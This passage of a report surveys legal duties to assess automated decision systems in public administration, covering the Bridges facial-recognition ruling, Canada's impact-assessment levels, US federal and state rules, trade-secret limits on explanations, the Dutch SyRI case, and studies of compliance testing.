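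Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that this duty extends to AI. If a recommendation strongly influences an official's decision, the official should inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. This would matter most when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision, because the Article 22C safeguards do not apply then.

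Later rulings limit the argument by leaving public bodies mainly to decide for themselves how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can work, since information about a system's reliability may be central to a rational decision. An official who has read a short summary of test results would probably meet the present standard, while one who has only a score and does not know how often it is wrong might not. A claimant must first learn that a score played a part, and even a successful one may get only a fresh decision.

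The Court of Appeal imposed a firmer duty in 2020, when it ruled on Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police over their use of live facial recognition. It found that the force had breached the equality duty that applies to public bodies because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court made this finding without clear evidence that the software was biased.

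Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considers the law as a whole "patchy and confused". Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee can only recommend these changes.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal government has a more specific duty. The 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into production. They must also test the data and the model for unintended bias. The assessment is a questionnaire on matters such as the system's purpose, its data and its effects on people. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels.

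| Level | Impact score | Can the system make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Yes |
| II | 26 to 50% | Yes |
| III | 51 to 75% | No, a person must |
| IV | 76 to 100% | No, a person must |

From Level II upwards, the department must also get at least one expert review. A department may take 15 per cent off its score if the safeguards it reports earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for them. This deduction would lower a score of 52 per cent to about 44 per cent, moving the system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a few generous answers could be enough to lower the system's level, although publication lets outsiders dispute them.

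In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including tests before use and a written impact assessment that covers data quality. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its own chief AI officer, who may want the system to succeed, grants a waiver.

States and cities have added their own rules. California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025, require many businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs and loans. The assessment must cover the system's logic and assumptions. New York City forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has, within the past year, compared selection rates by sex and ethnic group. The employer must publish a summary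 of the audit, but the law doesn't require the tool to reach any particular result or the auditor to ask why the tool uses an input.

### Trade secrets and suppliers

A supplier's secrecy can prevent an organisation from examining a system's design. In the Bridges case, the manufacturer of the facial recognition software withheld details of its training data for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found this understandable but held that it did not release the police from their own duty to examine the system. A public body that accepts such secrecy therefore takes a legal risk, and the obvious time to refuse is before signing the contract.

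The Court of Justice ruled similarly in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

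This procedure begins when a customer objects to a refusal, but a regulator or outside auditor could inspect a confidential design in the same way before launch. In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on how far trade secrets can limit explanations, so companies may soon know more clearly what they can withhold.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to transfer liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. For example, a small council that buys a welfare scoring system may be liable for a label that an engineer chose years ago for another customer.

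The Omnibus deals with part of this problem. If a benefits office adapts a company's general AI product to score claimants, the office becomes the provider in law and takes on the duties to test and document the system. The original company must give the office enough documentation, explain known limitations and allow technical access for tests, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the office responsible for testing and documenting the system without the company's documentation. Suppliers of components must agree in writing what information they will provide, and companies that break either obligation will risk a fine.

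These rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest, so the contract matters more for now. Before it buys a scoring system, the benefits office could demand the full list of features, the definition of the label, notice of every new version, and the right to run its own tests and publish the results. The supplier has little reason to agree to these terms after the purchase.

### The fear that people will game the criteria

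The Dutch state used a system called SyRI to link data from many public bodies and flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state kept the indicators and the risk model secret, partly because people who knew them might adjust their behaviour. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it breached the right to private life. The court could not verify how the system worked or rule out discrimination because of the secrecy.

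The fear that disclosure will help people cheat is reasonable for some inputs. If students know that DUO looks for people who live near their parents, someone who wants to cheat can register at a friend's flat on the other side of town. But the fear does not apply to age, which nobody can change, or to missed appointments, which claimants can avoid only by turning up. An office could also publish its features and keep the exact threshold secret. The argument is weakest against a confidential examination, because showing the list of features to an auditor or a judge does not help anyone cheat.

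### How public bodies design systems in practice

A legal duty to assess a design rests on the assumption that somebody in the organisation considers the whole design. In *Dismantling Digital Cages*, Sem Nouws, Marijn Janssen and Roel Dobbe (2022) examined whether this happens by observing and interviewing people in a consortium of public organisations that were working on algorithmic systems. A "digital cage" is their term for a system that creates its own version of reality by forcing people's lives into formal categories, which often leads to wrong decisions.

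The teams concentrated on the technical product and paid little attention to the values and legal principles behind it. Whether anyone considered the surrounding work, such as what caseworkers would do with a score, depended on the awareness of the individuals involved. They also treated design as a sequence of steps to complete once, with little provision for going back. Nouws and colleagues add that public bodies often ignored ways to prevent harm that were institutional rather than technical.

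This is a qualitative study of one consortium, so it cannot show how common these habits are. But they would undermine an impact assessment. A team that sees its job as building a model will probably describe the model accurately and leave out the confusing change-of-address form that produces the errors. If design runs in one direction, the assessment is likely to come after the label and the supplier are fixed, when only small changes are still possible. A law that requires an assessment "before first use" permits this, because the assessment can be done as late as the day before launch.

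### Whether anyone can test for compliance

Regulators then have to judge whether a system was seriously examined or someone only filled in a form. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum (2025) discuss this difficulty in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. Regulators can use a checklist, which is simple but may reveal little about whether oversight works. They can also run experiments to see whether overseers catch errors, but these are expensive and depend heavily on the setting. A result from one welfare office may not apply in another, or in the same office after a software update. The legal standards are also hard to measure, since the AI Act requires "effective" oversight but doesn't specify a success rate.

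Langer, Lazar and Baum discuss people who oversee systems in use, but a regulator would have much the same trouble checking the examination of a design. It can easily check that an impact assessment exists and is signed and dated. To find out whether the examiners understood the label, it would have to question them or repeat some of their work. The Omnibus reduces the paperwork. The EU's AI Office must produce a template questionnaire for the rights assessment, including an automated tool to help deployers fill it in, and deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessment. This will save offices from writing the same thing twice, but it will also make it easier to complete an assessment without thinking.

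Some calculations are easier to verify than human judgement. A regulator with access to the model and the data could recount the wrong flags in each group to check the office's figures. It could also ask for earlier versions of the assessment, along with the inputs the office rejected. If a dozen drafts led to no change in the design, the regulator would have good reason to look more closely.

New York City's hiring law shows that a regulator may not know whom to inspect. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The investigators could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered, and it does not have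 to publish anything if it decides the tool is not covered.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that concludes its system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a field the Act lists as high-risk, must write down its reasons before launch and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. National authorities can ask to see the reasons, and the database gives them a list of the systems that providers have exempted in this way.
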